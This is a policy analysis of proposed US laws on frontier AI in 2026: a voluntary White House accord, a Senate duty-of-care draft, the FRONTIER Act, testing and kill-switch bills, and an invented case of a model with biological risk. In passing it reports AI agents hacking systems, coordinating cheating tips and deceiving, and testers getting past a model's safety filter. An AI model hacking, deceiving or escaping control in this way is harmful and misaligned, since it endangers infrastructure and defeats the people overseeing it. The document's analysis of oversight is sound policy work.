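Two weeks later Trump and Johnson received AI executives at the White House. That morning, at the launch of a government chatbot, Trump had promised to "never stifle" the technology. In the afternoon he announced a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" was his new term for all AI, and he signed an order that day telling agencies to use the term.

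The executives who signed with him were Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord provides for four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, set out in detail:

- Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should monitor their capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
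- An internal team should check that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board should receive all these reports and see that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The design is sensible for a company that wants to catch its own problems. The outside audit would add a check that many firms avoid, and the clause about hacking addresses incidents that three signatories, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, had disclosed. But the companies were already taking some of these steps, or had promised to.

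The accord had hardly any enforcement. Mascellino reported that it created no new legal requirements. Johnson called its commitments "voluntary on behalf of the industry", and Trump called them "morally binding". Trump expected the companies to police each other. He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the whole enterprise, and said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. Neither a committee nor an overseer can impose a penalty without the legal power to do so. In the four layers, the auditors report to the company's own board, so rival companies would have little information to use in policing each other.

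The accord also covers only the six companies that signed it. Microsoft did not sign, though it had published its own code of conduct earlier that month.

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" and that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text was compatible with both views. It said that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", but gave no date or condition for doing so. Vice President JD Vance, speaking the same day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

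Trump had nonetheless implicitly conceded that AI could go wrong. Fifteen days after calling the fear of AI a hoax, he signed a document whose first item was monitoring whether models behave as their developers intend.

### From the accord to Shenzhen

On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The choice of an intelligence chief conflicted with a September request from Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, that the Commerce Department handle AI safety in public view "rather than buried inside the national security apparatus".

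Trump's tone had changed by November 19, when he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements, and we have to be very careful in managing those". He also rejected regulation, though news reports differed on what kind. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quoted him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", whereas Business Standard's headline described him as warning against "robust regulations". The difference matters for Congress because a president who objects only to international rules could still sign an American law, while one who objects to robust rules might veto any bill strong enough to worry the industry.

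Even in the milder version, Trump went on to oppose "anything to control and stifle" the technology, a phrase that could also cover a domestic law. Between September and November he had moved from denying the danger to saying that someone must manage it, but he had not accepted that a regulator backed by law should do so.

### Republicans who wanted something in law

Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the "hoax" label. He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out rules for itself and what should happen to companies that broke them. Congress could then "codify some of them".

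This order has the advantage that people who understand the technology would write the first version, but the companies would decide what counts as a violation. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, told the Senate the same day that her colleagues should stop "saying the industry can do what it wants". She asked for strong federal standards and independent testing.

The accord resembled the first half of Tillis's plan. Zuckerberg said the company leaders had drafted its principles themselves. The accord lacked the second half, in which a company faces consequences for breaking the principles. Those consequences could come later, but a voluntary agreement gives the companies and their allies in Congress an easy reason to put off a binding one.

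Josh Hawley did not want to wait for the industry, and with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal he proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced AI, including tests for loss of control. He said the administration was already doing some testing informally, and he wanted "a little more process around it" so that everyone knew it would continue.

Recent history supported his position. Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and signed an order creating a voluntary review of new models 17 months later, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) recounted. A president can revoke his own orders or a predecessor's without Congress, so they are easier to undo than a statute.

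Many of Hawley's Republican colleagues objected to mandatory testing on principle. "The less government is involved in this, the better," Tom McClintock of California told NOTUS. The quality of the tests would also depend on the testers, and CAISI, the federal office that already examined models, was small. A weak test could do harm if companies used a pass as proof that a model was safe.

Neither senator's party was ready to act. Republican senators met over lunch on September 15, the day after Trump's posts, and several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in any depth.

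### Sanders and Bannon

The strongest supporters of restricting AI came from opposite ends of politics. On September 15, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a nationalist who had been Trump's chief strategist in his first term, spoke separately at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington, and both called for restrictions on the technology.

Sanders is concerned about accidents and hacking, but he has also asked whether AI serves the public or its owners. In June he announced plans for a fund that would give the federal government a 50 percent stake in major AI firms. He argued that AI companies had built their models from the public's writing, art and online posts, so the public should own part of the result. Government representatives on company boards could then block decisions that hurt people, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026).

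Trump was interested, and told reporters on June 5 that the American public could become "a partner" in the companies. But joint ownership might weaken oversight, because a government that held half the shares and paid for public services with the dividends would lose money whenever it told a company to hold back a profitable model.

Bannon's appearance was notable mostly because he belonged to Trump's movement but disagreed with Trump about AI, which the president was making part of his legacy. If the NOTUS count is roughly right, he did not represent many Republicans in Congress. He had more potential support among voters, because most supporters of both parties opposed new data centers near their homes. But opposing a data center is very different from wanting limits on AI research, and Sanders and Bannon had not yet shown that people who opposed data centers would vote for such limits.

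The China argument is strongest against this group, because a stricter American limit would put the United States at a greater disadvantage if China ignored it. Their best answer is Altman's argument about recklessness, though he and Sanders would agree on little else.

### Why some Democrats were ready to wait

Jeffries, the House minority leader, said on September 14 that the situation required "decisive congressional action immediately", in line with what leading figures in AI were saying about slowing down. Taken literally, his statement was closer to Amodei's position than to most of the bills in Congress. He cited Trahan, who had written a bill with the California Republican Jay Obernolte, as an example of his party's work.

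The draft that the two released in June was an awkward example, because a House Democratic commission on AI declared the same day that it "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The main complaint was that it would suspend some state laws for three years. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest labor federation, and the American Civil Liberties Union opposed it for that reason. Jeffries could therefore demand immediate action, but he had no bill that his own members would support.

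Two days after his statement, NPR reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control one or both chambers in January. The plan predated the September warnings. In June, Ted Lieu of California, one of the commission's leaders, said it would have a framework for Jeffries by the end of the year, "for when Democrats are in control next year".

Waiting had advantages for Democrats. In January they might write their own bill instead of amending a Republican one, and they would have less need to accept limits on state laws to get a deal. Waiting also gave them time to settle their own differences. NOTUS found that many Democrats were uncomfortable being called critics of AI, partly because they did not want to seem hostile to innovation. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, pointed to the industry's election spending as another influence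 on members.

Waiting also looked reasonable because the election was so close. Late in September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Members who preferred to wait were therefore giving up little chance of passing anything stronger.

But even if Democrats won the election, Trump would still be president, and a Democratic majority in the Senate would still need Republican votes to reach 60. Democrats would control the agenda and have a better bargaining position, but the final bill would have to satisfy many of the same people as before. If Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months was right, waiting for the new Congress would also use up nearly four of those months.

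Some Democrats chose not to wait. In September, Lieu himself was urging colleagues to support a bill he had written with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, that would require an emergency shutdown mechanism for powerful models. In the Senate, Klobuchar was still negotiating with Thune and Cruz.

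## What the Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune draft would do

Thune and Klobuchar had written an AI bill together before. They introduced the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023, and the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell then chaired, approved it in July 2024. The full Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed when that Congress ended.

The earlier bill sorted AI systems by their use, whereas the frontier bills of 2026 sort them by how powerful they are. As introduced, it covered "high-impact" systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job, a loan or a home, and required companies to report on how they designed and managed them. It had stricter rules for "critical-impact" systems, such as those that run power grids or inform criminal justice. Companies would have had to assess the risks of these systems, check their own compliance with standards set by the Commerce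 Department, and certify it to the department. A chatbot that could explain how to grow a deadly virus would probably have escaped the stricter rules unless someone used it in one of the listed settings.

Cruz seemed an unlikely partner for a successor bill. After he took over the committee in 2025, Cantwell used a hearing to praise several AI bills, including this one, that had "kind of got stuck in the lame duck". Cruz appeared to oppose all such interventions, according to *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. That September he released his own plan for a "light-touch" approach, along with a bill to create a regulatory "sandbox", generally an arrangement for trying out products under relaxed rules. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) noted that the plan could override state regulations. By September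 2026 he was negotiating over new federal duties for AI companies.

The talks began before that month's warnings. On July 30 Klobuchar said that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess, according to *US AI bill on horizon with Senate leader as cosponsor* (Whitford, 2026), published by the regulatory news service MLex. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic almost six weeks later, so his resignation cannot have started the work, although LaCasse describes it as the main motive. The Semafor article that LaCasse cites, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026), says only that Coxon's warning jolted some lawmakers when work on the bill had already begun.

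### Where the details come from

The three senators did not publish the text, but Gold found that by September 10 advocacy groups and the leading AI companies it would regulate were sending Senate staff feedback on it.

Most of the reported details come from two Reuters articles by Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (September 11) and *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (September 14). Both rely on unnamed Senate aides and lobbyists.

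| Reported provision | Rozen's sources | What the three senators said publicly |
|---|---|---|
| A duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Two Senate aides | Nothing about a duty of care |
| The commerce secretary may ask for proof of reasonable steps | One aide and one lobbyist | Nothing about this power |
| The secretary may send government auditors to test models | The same aide and lobbyist | Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to "verify and test models" |
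| The government may block a release, and the company may go to court | Aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks | Nothing about blocking or courts |
| States may not enforce their own laws on certain AI risks | Senate aides and, in the second article, a lobbyist | Nothing about state laws |

Rozen had more than one source for every provision, and the sources agree with each other. But aides may describe a draft in ways that suit their senator, and lobbyists have clients with a stake in the result. Rozen stressed that negotiators were still debating the whole draft. The reports are good evidence of what negotiators were considering in mid-September, but much weaker evidence of what a final bill would have contained.

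### A duty to take reasonable steps

The Senate draft would apply to AI models with the most advanced capabilities. Rozen named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies with such models, but did not report a threshold. Someone would have to measure a model's capabilities before knowing whether the law covered it, unlike under the state laws, which use computing power as the test.

Developers of these models would have a duty of care. One aide said they would need to design their products with the goal of preventing "catastrophic risks". Cruz wrote on X that the legislation would address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", while Klobuchar referred more broadly to "the greatest risks posed by AI models". The summer's incidents involved hacking, so if Cruz's description was complete, the draft did not cover the kind of event that had alarmed Congress.

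Courts usually enforce a duty of care after someone suffers harm and sues, by deciding whether the defendant took reasonable precautions. Lawsuits are of limited use against a catastrophe, since there may be thousands of victims and the damages may exceed everything the company owns. The Senate draft would have let the government enforce the duty before any harm occurred. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products.

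Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable". In negligence cases, American courts often weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Under a formula Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, skipping a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss (B < P × L).

In a hypothetical case, an AI-assisted epidemic would cause $1 trillion in damage, and six more weeks of safety work would cost the developer $50 million. If the work would remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of the epidemic, it is worth $100 million and the developer must do it. If it would remove a 1-in-a-million chance, it is worth only $1 million and the developer may skip it. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for an event that has never happened, so the developer and the Commerce Department could both apply the formula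 honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

Courts also look at what others in the same business do. A developer might point out that its safeguards match its rivals', or that it follows the White House accord of September 29. Hand rejected that kind of defense in 1932, when he held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying radios even though few tugs had them, because an entire industry can be careless. Congress could settle what counts as "reasonable" by defining the word in the bill or telling the department to write detailed standards, but Rozen's sources did not describe either provision.

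The headline of Rozen's first article refers to "known" major risks. If the duty covered only risks a developer already knew about, a developer could reduce its obligations by testing less. An ordinary duty of care avoids this problem because it also covers risks that a careful developer would have discovered. The headline is not statutory language, so it does not prove that the negotiators had chosen the narrower version.

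### Blocking a release

Negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block the release of models it judged unsafe. Companies could challenge such a decision in federal court. The extent of that power was still under discussion.

Unlike the June export controls on Anthropic, the draft would at least have given a company a clear way to go to court. It would also have let the government act against a dangerous model without pretending that the problem was foreign access.

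Still, it matters a great deal who has to go to court. On Rozen's account, the government would decide first and the company would then challenge the decision. The model would presumably stay off the market in the meantime, unless a judge suspended the order. Under the alternative, the government would need an injunction, a court order that forbids an action, before it could stop a release. The government would then have to persuade the judge, and a fast-moving company might release the model before the judge ruled.

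According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to…*, which relays reporting by Punchbowl, a Washington news outlet, Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power". This could mean a power to issue orders itself or to keep asking courts for them. Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process, so it may have objected only to the form of the power. The company also pushed for a requirement to disclose risks to the public, which suggests that the version under discussion lacked one that Anthropic considered strong enough.

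### An invented case: a model with a biological risk

Suppose a developer called Alder has trained a new model. Alder's own testers find that the model can help a biology student avoid the mistakes that usually ruin an attempt to grow a dangerous virus. Alder plans to release the model in six weeks.

Alder has to act first, because the duty of care requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent a catastrophe. It could train the model to refuse such requests, add a filter that checks its answers, offer it only to vetted laboratories, or delay the release. Rozen's articles do not describe any obligation to tell the government what the testers found. If there is none, the commerce secretary might learn of the danger only from a whistleblower, a newspaper, or a voluntary disclosure by Alder.

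If the secretary does find out and asks for proof of reasonable steps, Alder would send its test results and a description of its new filter. The reports give no deadline for this reply and no penalty for a late, incomplete or false one. It is also unclear from the reports whether Alder could keep selling access to older models with a similar weakness while the secretary considered the evidence.

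The secretary then sends auditors. They will want to test the model both with and without the filter, because a filter that stops ordinary users may fail against a determined one. To test it without the filter, they need access to the version that Alder keeps inside the company, which the power to test "products" may or may not cover. The auditors would probably come from CAISI, the department's small office for testing AI, though many of the government's specialists in nuclear and biological weapons work elsewhere.

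After two weeks the auditors get around the filter in 3 of 200 attempts. Alder replies that the answers were incomplete and that a student could find most of the information in textbooks. The auditors think that the model's ability to correct a student's errors is more dangerous than any single fact. Alder and the auditors could both be right about the evidence and still disagree about whether the release is safe, and the government blocks it.

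Rozen's sources said that "the U.S. government" would have this power, but did not say whether the secretary, the president or someone else would use it. It is also unclear from the reporting how dangerous a model must be before the government could block it, how long a block could last, and whether the government could instead allow a limited release to hospitals and universities.

Alder sues. If the law set no standard of review, a judge would normally ask whether the decision was arbitrary or lacked a reasoned basis, and would not repeat the scientific assessment, which would favor the government. Requiring the judge to decide the question afresh would favor Alder, but the judge would then have to settle a dispute between virologists. Some of the evidence would have to stay secret, because a public filing explaining how the auditors got past the filter would help the people the law was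 meant to stop.

If Alder loses, it cannot release the model, but it may still be able to use it internally to write code and run experiments. A power over releases would not clearly cover such use. This gap matters because the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test.

If Alder planned to publish the model's weights, a block would have to come before the release to be effective, because anyone could copy the weights once they were online and no court order could recall the copies. If Alder kept the weights and sold access over the internet, the government could still shut the service down later.

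### Cantwell's case for federal testing

Cantwell was not one of the three negotiators, but Rozen reported that she had weighed in on the legislation. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that she posted her concerns on X on September 9. She wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models before Congress could call the legislation "meaningful". The tests would cover cyberattacks as well as biological and nuclear weapons.

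Cantwell had argued this more fully at a committee hearing in late July, a little over a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. She said some people were proposing a "self-certification model" so that the country could move fast. She thought the first priority was to agree on the right security layers, which would take some of the smartest people in the federal government. Her witness, Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, said that no other field answered serious safety and national security concerns with paperwork. The exchange appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*, a release from her side of the committee.

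Expertise is the strongest part of this argument. To judge whether a model gives real help with a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know how to build one, and much of that knowledge is classified. Private companies cannot simply hire people and let them use classified knowledge, but the Energy Department's national laboratories already employ people who can. In the invented case, those experts could have told Alder and the auditors how much the model's advice would help a student.

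"Self-certification" describes the 2023 bill better than the Senate draft as Rozen reported it, since the draft would allow, but not require, government auditors to test models themselves. A commerce secretary who disliked regulation might never send them. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, served a president who had just called fears about AI a hoax. Under Cantwell's approach, the most powerful models would face a test whoever was in office. Klobuchar's statement was closer to Cantwell's position than the reported text was, because she also spoke of "requiring developers to work with government experts".

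Mandatory testing has drawbacks. Every new frontier model would have to wait for testing, and a shortage of qualified testers could delay harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Tests can also miss dangers that the laboratory hasn't thought of. Before the summer, few people would have thought to check whether agents would coordinate a hack on a message board. These problems are reasons to staff the tests well and keep monitoring models after release, but not good reasons to leave the tests optional.

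Cantwell had moved toward firmer rules. Her Future of AI Innovation Act would have given CAISI a basis in law and created places to test models with the national laboratories, but its standards would have been voluntary, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Young, Hickenlooper and Blackburn Reintroduce Bill*. AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026) reported that in March 2026 she said she was "committed" to a federal standard that would give people "genuine assurance that AI is safe to use". She therefore already accepted that Congress should regulate AI, but objected to how the negotiators proposed to do it. On October 7 she released her own principles, which Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covered.

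### The letter of September 16

A week after Cantwell's post, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to Thune and Schumer about what any Senate framework should contain, without naming the Senate draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that signed the letter, published it on its website (ARI, 2026). The other signatories ranged from Consumer Reports and Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman whom the super PACs had fought over, signed as an individual.

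They wanted the government, "not AI companies", to set binding safety standards. A duty of care only partly does this, because the law sets a goal, the company chooses how to meet it, and an official or judge decides afterward whether the choice was good enough. With a fixed standard, Alder would know in advance, for example, that it may not release a model whose filter fails more than once in 10,000 attempts. The public would know it too, and an official friendly to the company would find it harder to overlook a failure.

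But fixed standards are slow to write. A federal agency often needs a year or more to propose a rule, take comments and finish it, and by then the companies may have released several new generations of models. A company can also comply with an outdated rule while ignoring a new danger. It would probably be best for Congress to impose a general duty and for an agency to add detailed standards that it can update. Nothing in Rozen's articles rules this out, but her sources did not describe it.

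The signatories also asked for mandatory, independent audits. The auditors in the Senate draft would be independent of the company, but they would work for the administration and visit at the secretary's discretion. The letter called for scrutiny before companies deploy models "both internally and externally". Such a requirement would close the gap that lets Alder use its blocked model in-house. It would also give the government a say over research tools that customers never see, a large power whose limits the signatories did not explain.

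Finally, they wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. This conflicted with the provision that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

The signatories overstated their case when they wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. California already required safety disclosures, and outside researchers had published an account of the Hugging Face hack. Their complaint about incomplete disclosure was better founded, as the German wiki episode had shown. Voluntary disclosure had produced useful information but had also let a company withhold some, which is a sound argument for making disclosure compulsory.

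The Senate draft, as Rozen described it, met none of the signatories' three demands, which they called the "minimum threshold" for a federal framework.

### Why the sponsors wanted a narrower bill

The three sponsors never published a full defense of their approach, so any account of their reasons has to rely on short statements and on what the reported provisions would have achieved.

Thune told reporters on September 14 that Congress could put guardrails around the "more consequential threats" without harming the country's ability to stay ahead in the AI race. A bill limited to catastrophic risks would leave most AI companies and most uses of AI alone. A start-up that sells a scheduling assistant, for example, would not have to prove anything to the commerce secretary. A duty of care would not require even the largest developers to wait for permission before each release, which partly answers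 the objection about China.

Another advantage of Cruz's focus on biological and nuclear threats is that Republicans who distrust regulation can still agree that the government should keep people from building weapons of mass destruction. A bill on that subject does not have to settle arguments about jobs, copyright or political bias in chatbots. The focus also suited Cruz, who had asked for light regulation a year earlier. Hacking is harder to fit into such a bill because the skill that lets a model attack a network also helps a company defend one. That may be why Cruz left hacking out of his description, though he gave no reason.

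Klobuchar told Gold that "it's clear we need to act now and not wait". OpenAI's Chris Lehane similarly asked for "a bias toward meaningful action over policy perfection". Congress could pass a basic duty first and add stricter testing later. This argument is reasonable if later Congresses return to the subject. It is less convincing for a bill that would also override state laws, because the states would immediately lose some of their protections in exchange for federal ones that might stay weak for years.

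By the end of the month, the sponsors had not won over the rest of the Senate, and Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled. Trump claimed that he already had enough power over AI companies, which Rozen took as a sign that the president would not sign any bill with new rules for them.

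## The competing bills

The Senate draft was one of several proposals to regulate frontier models in 2026. Many of the others had sponsors from both parties, but in mid-September Roll Call reported that no bill seemed to have "a critical mass of support". Some of the proposals would make companies disclose risks or hand over models for testing. Others would help victims sue, ban the most powerful systems, or let the government shut a system down.

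### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal started as the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4 to get comments before introducing a bill. It covered the workforce, education and research as well as frontier models. Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

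On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with two more sponsors from each party. The bill includes only one part of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, and the sponsors rewrote that part. The June draft applied its main duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill also counts what a company spends on AI, and it drops the three-year limit on overriding state laws. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

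The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts companies into three tiers. Each tier has its own duties and those of the tiers below it:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. When it releases a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a report that includes the results of its catastrophic risk assessments. It must also report serious safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
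- A large frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it does.
- A very large frontier developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a Commerce Department license, which reports on the company's safety at least every six months.

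The yearly auditor checks only whether the company keeps its own promises, while the licensed verifier has to judge whether those promises are good enough. Under the bill, a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. For example, a model expected to produce $100 billion in benefits would pass if the chance of it causing a $10 trillion catastrophe was below 1 percent. Many people would find a risk close to 1 percent far too high, and a company that forecast larger benefits could justify taking even more risk.

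The 72-hour rule would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, because the bill lists "loss of control" of a model as an incident and includes models in internal use. It is less clear whether the rule would have covered the German wiki, because deception by a model counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could have argued that swapping tips on cheating did not meet that standard. The bill does not define loss of control, so the Commerce Department could have disagreed.

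### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The act would let companies release models without prior approval, but the commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". To count as catastrophic, a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

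This exclusion could give a legal defense to Alder, the invented developer whose model could help a student grow a dangerous virus, because Alder argues that most of the answers were in textbooks.

If Alder lost that argument, the secretary could issue a provisional order of up to 45 days before making a full finding. Alder would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written facts and reasons and would last 90 days, but the secretary could renew it repeatedly by making new findings.

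Alder could challenge the provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds. A judge could overturn the final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Six weeks off the market is costly for a company whose rivals are releasing new models, but a court case begun on the first day could take longer than a real emergency allows.

An emergency order could stop Alder not only from releasing the model but also from using it internally or developing it further. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. The maximum fine for breaking the disclosure and verification rules is $1 million per violation per day.

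The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". This is broader than the usual meaning of "imminent", because a risk can be present for years without causing any harm. A secretary who wanted to stop a model could use this wording, although the department would have to show evidence at the hearing.

The bill also limits the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 would be unenforceable if it were based on such a risk. Officials might still get around this limit by giving a different national security reason.

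State attorneys general could sue to enforce the disclosure and verification rules, a useful safeguard if the federal administration disliked them. But a case brought by the US attorney general over the same violations would put the state's case on hold. A federal official friendly to the company could use this to keep a state from pursuing its case.

### Who objected to the FRONTIER Act

The bill's main weakness, apart from its effect on state laws, is that its requirements would take effect slowly. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their frameworks. The Commerce Department could take 180 days to write licensing rules for verifiers, and very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the first suitable verifier was licensed. By Amodei's September estimate, AI agents could threaten the whole internet well before then, and only the emergency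 orders could deal with a danger that soon.

The thresholds are a second problem because the department could raise them but not lower them. If better methods let a company build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the department could not bring that company under the law unless Congress amended it.

In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), ARI preferred the July bill to the June draft but still wanted major changes. An industry critic of the June draft told Roll Call that its "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing requirements could expose trade secrets. The July bill partly addresses this concern by letting companies redact trade secrets from public reports and restrict how auditors handle documents. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep.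 Jay Obernolte's office, quotes co-sponsor Scott Franklin of Florida as saying the bill covered only a "handful of companies" and would spare start-ups.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, told those who wanted a stronger bill that this one was "not perfect" but that the country needed something that could "actually pass this Congress". Trahan said in September that the bill should "just be the start". Some of the rules have to be delayed because auditors and verifiers cannot start work immediately. The reason the thresholds should only go up is less clear, and the sponsors could change that without making the bill less appealing to Republicans.

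### Hawley and Blumenthal: testing by the Energy Department

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in fall 2025, before the summer 2026 break-ins. It covers systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and would create a testing program in the Energy Department. Developers would have to give the department information about their systems and could not deploy a system without complying, CircleID reported when the senators were preparing the bill. Breaking these rules would cost a company at least $1 million a day.

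The tests would check for loss of control and for ways hostile groups could misuse a system. The energy secretary would report to Congress every year and recommend further oversight. The choice of the Energy Department fits Cantwell's argument for using the national laboratories.

*Congress needs an AI framework now* (Knapp, 2026), by an advocate at the Alliance for Secure AI, presented the bill as pre-deployment testing. That is accurate, but a company complies by cooperating with the program, whatever the results. Alder could hand over everything the department wanted, receive an alarming result, and release its model anyway. The senators' design has some logic, since nobody yet knew what the passing standard should be and the annual reports would help Congress set one. ARI welcomed the bill as "a serious attempt" at transparency and accountability. Until Congress acted on a report, though,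 the department could know that a model was dangerous but have no clear power to stop it.

In a September letter, the two senators pressed congressional leaders to hold a vote. They wrote that hacks by "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed any lingering doubt that agents could wreak havoc on computer infrastructure, and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). In a September 29 Washington Post op-ed, Hawley called for mandatory testing on national security grounds (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026). The Senate left for the election without voting on the bill.

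### Lieu and Moran: a kill switch

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act in July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack. According to Steptoe's summary, developers of covered systems would have to be able to cut off users, suspend accounts or patterns of use that pose certain risks, and shut the whole system down. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules.

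Companies would have 15 days to report an incident covered by the rules. Once the homeland security secretary found that one had occurred, the secretary could order the company to act in proportion to the danger, up to a shutdown. The company could ask the secretary to reconsider. The secretary would audit the company's compliance and report to Congress. Violators would face civil penalties.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop Alder's model before anyone misused it. The kill switch bill would let the government act only after an incident, so it would be better suited to a runaway agent than to Alder's virus problem, where the first incident might be an epidemic.

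The Trump administration argued that heavy restrictions could make the United States less competitive. This is a weak argument against requiring an off switch, since having one doesn't slow anything down unless someone uses it. Rep. Lieu's office answered the administration by quoting Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group: "Brakes are the reason cars go fast." Beall meant that people trust a powerful technology more readily when they can control it.

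A more serious problem is that the switch might not work when the government needed it. Somebody first has to notice the problem, and OpenAI's agents hacked for several days. The company also has to control every copy of the model, which it cannot do once the weights leak or are published. Beall's comparison with brakes does not address this. The bill would still be useful for models that stay on a company's servers, but it also needs strong security for the weights and good monitoring.

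### The AI Safety Board bill and Cruz's objection

On September 29, as Trump and Johnson hosted the AI executives at the White House, Senate Democrats tried to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, with Mark Warner asking for unanimous consent. The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls for developers.

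Frontier developers would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before releasing it. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if the incident posed an imminent threat to national security. Roll Call described these duties but not the penalty for ignoring them. Alder, which planned to release its model in six weeks, would miss that date by three days even if it gave the board access immediately.

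The bill went further than one Warner had written in July, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would have given the National Security Agency access to a model 21 days before release. A board would have developed best practices for companies, with no power to enforce them. A company that failed to provide access would have had seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, or face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The July bill defined frontier models by how well they performed at dangerous tasks, so it would have covered a dangerous model that took little computing power to train.

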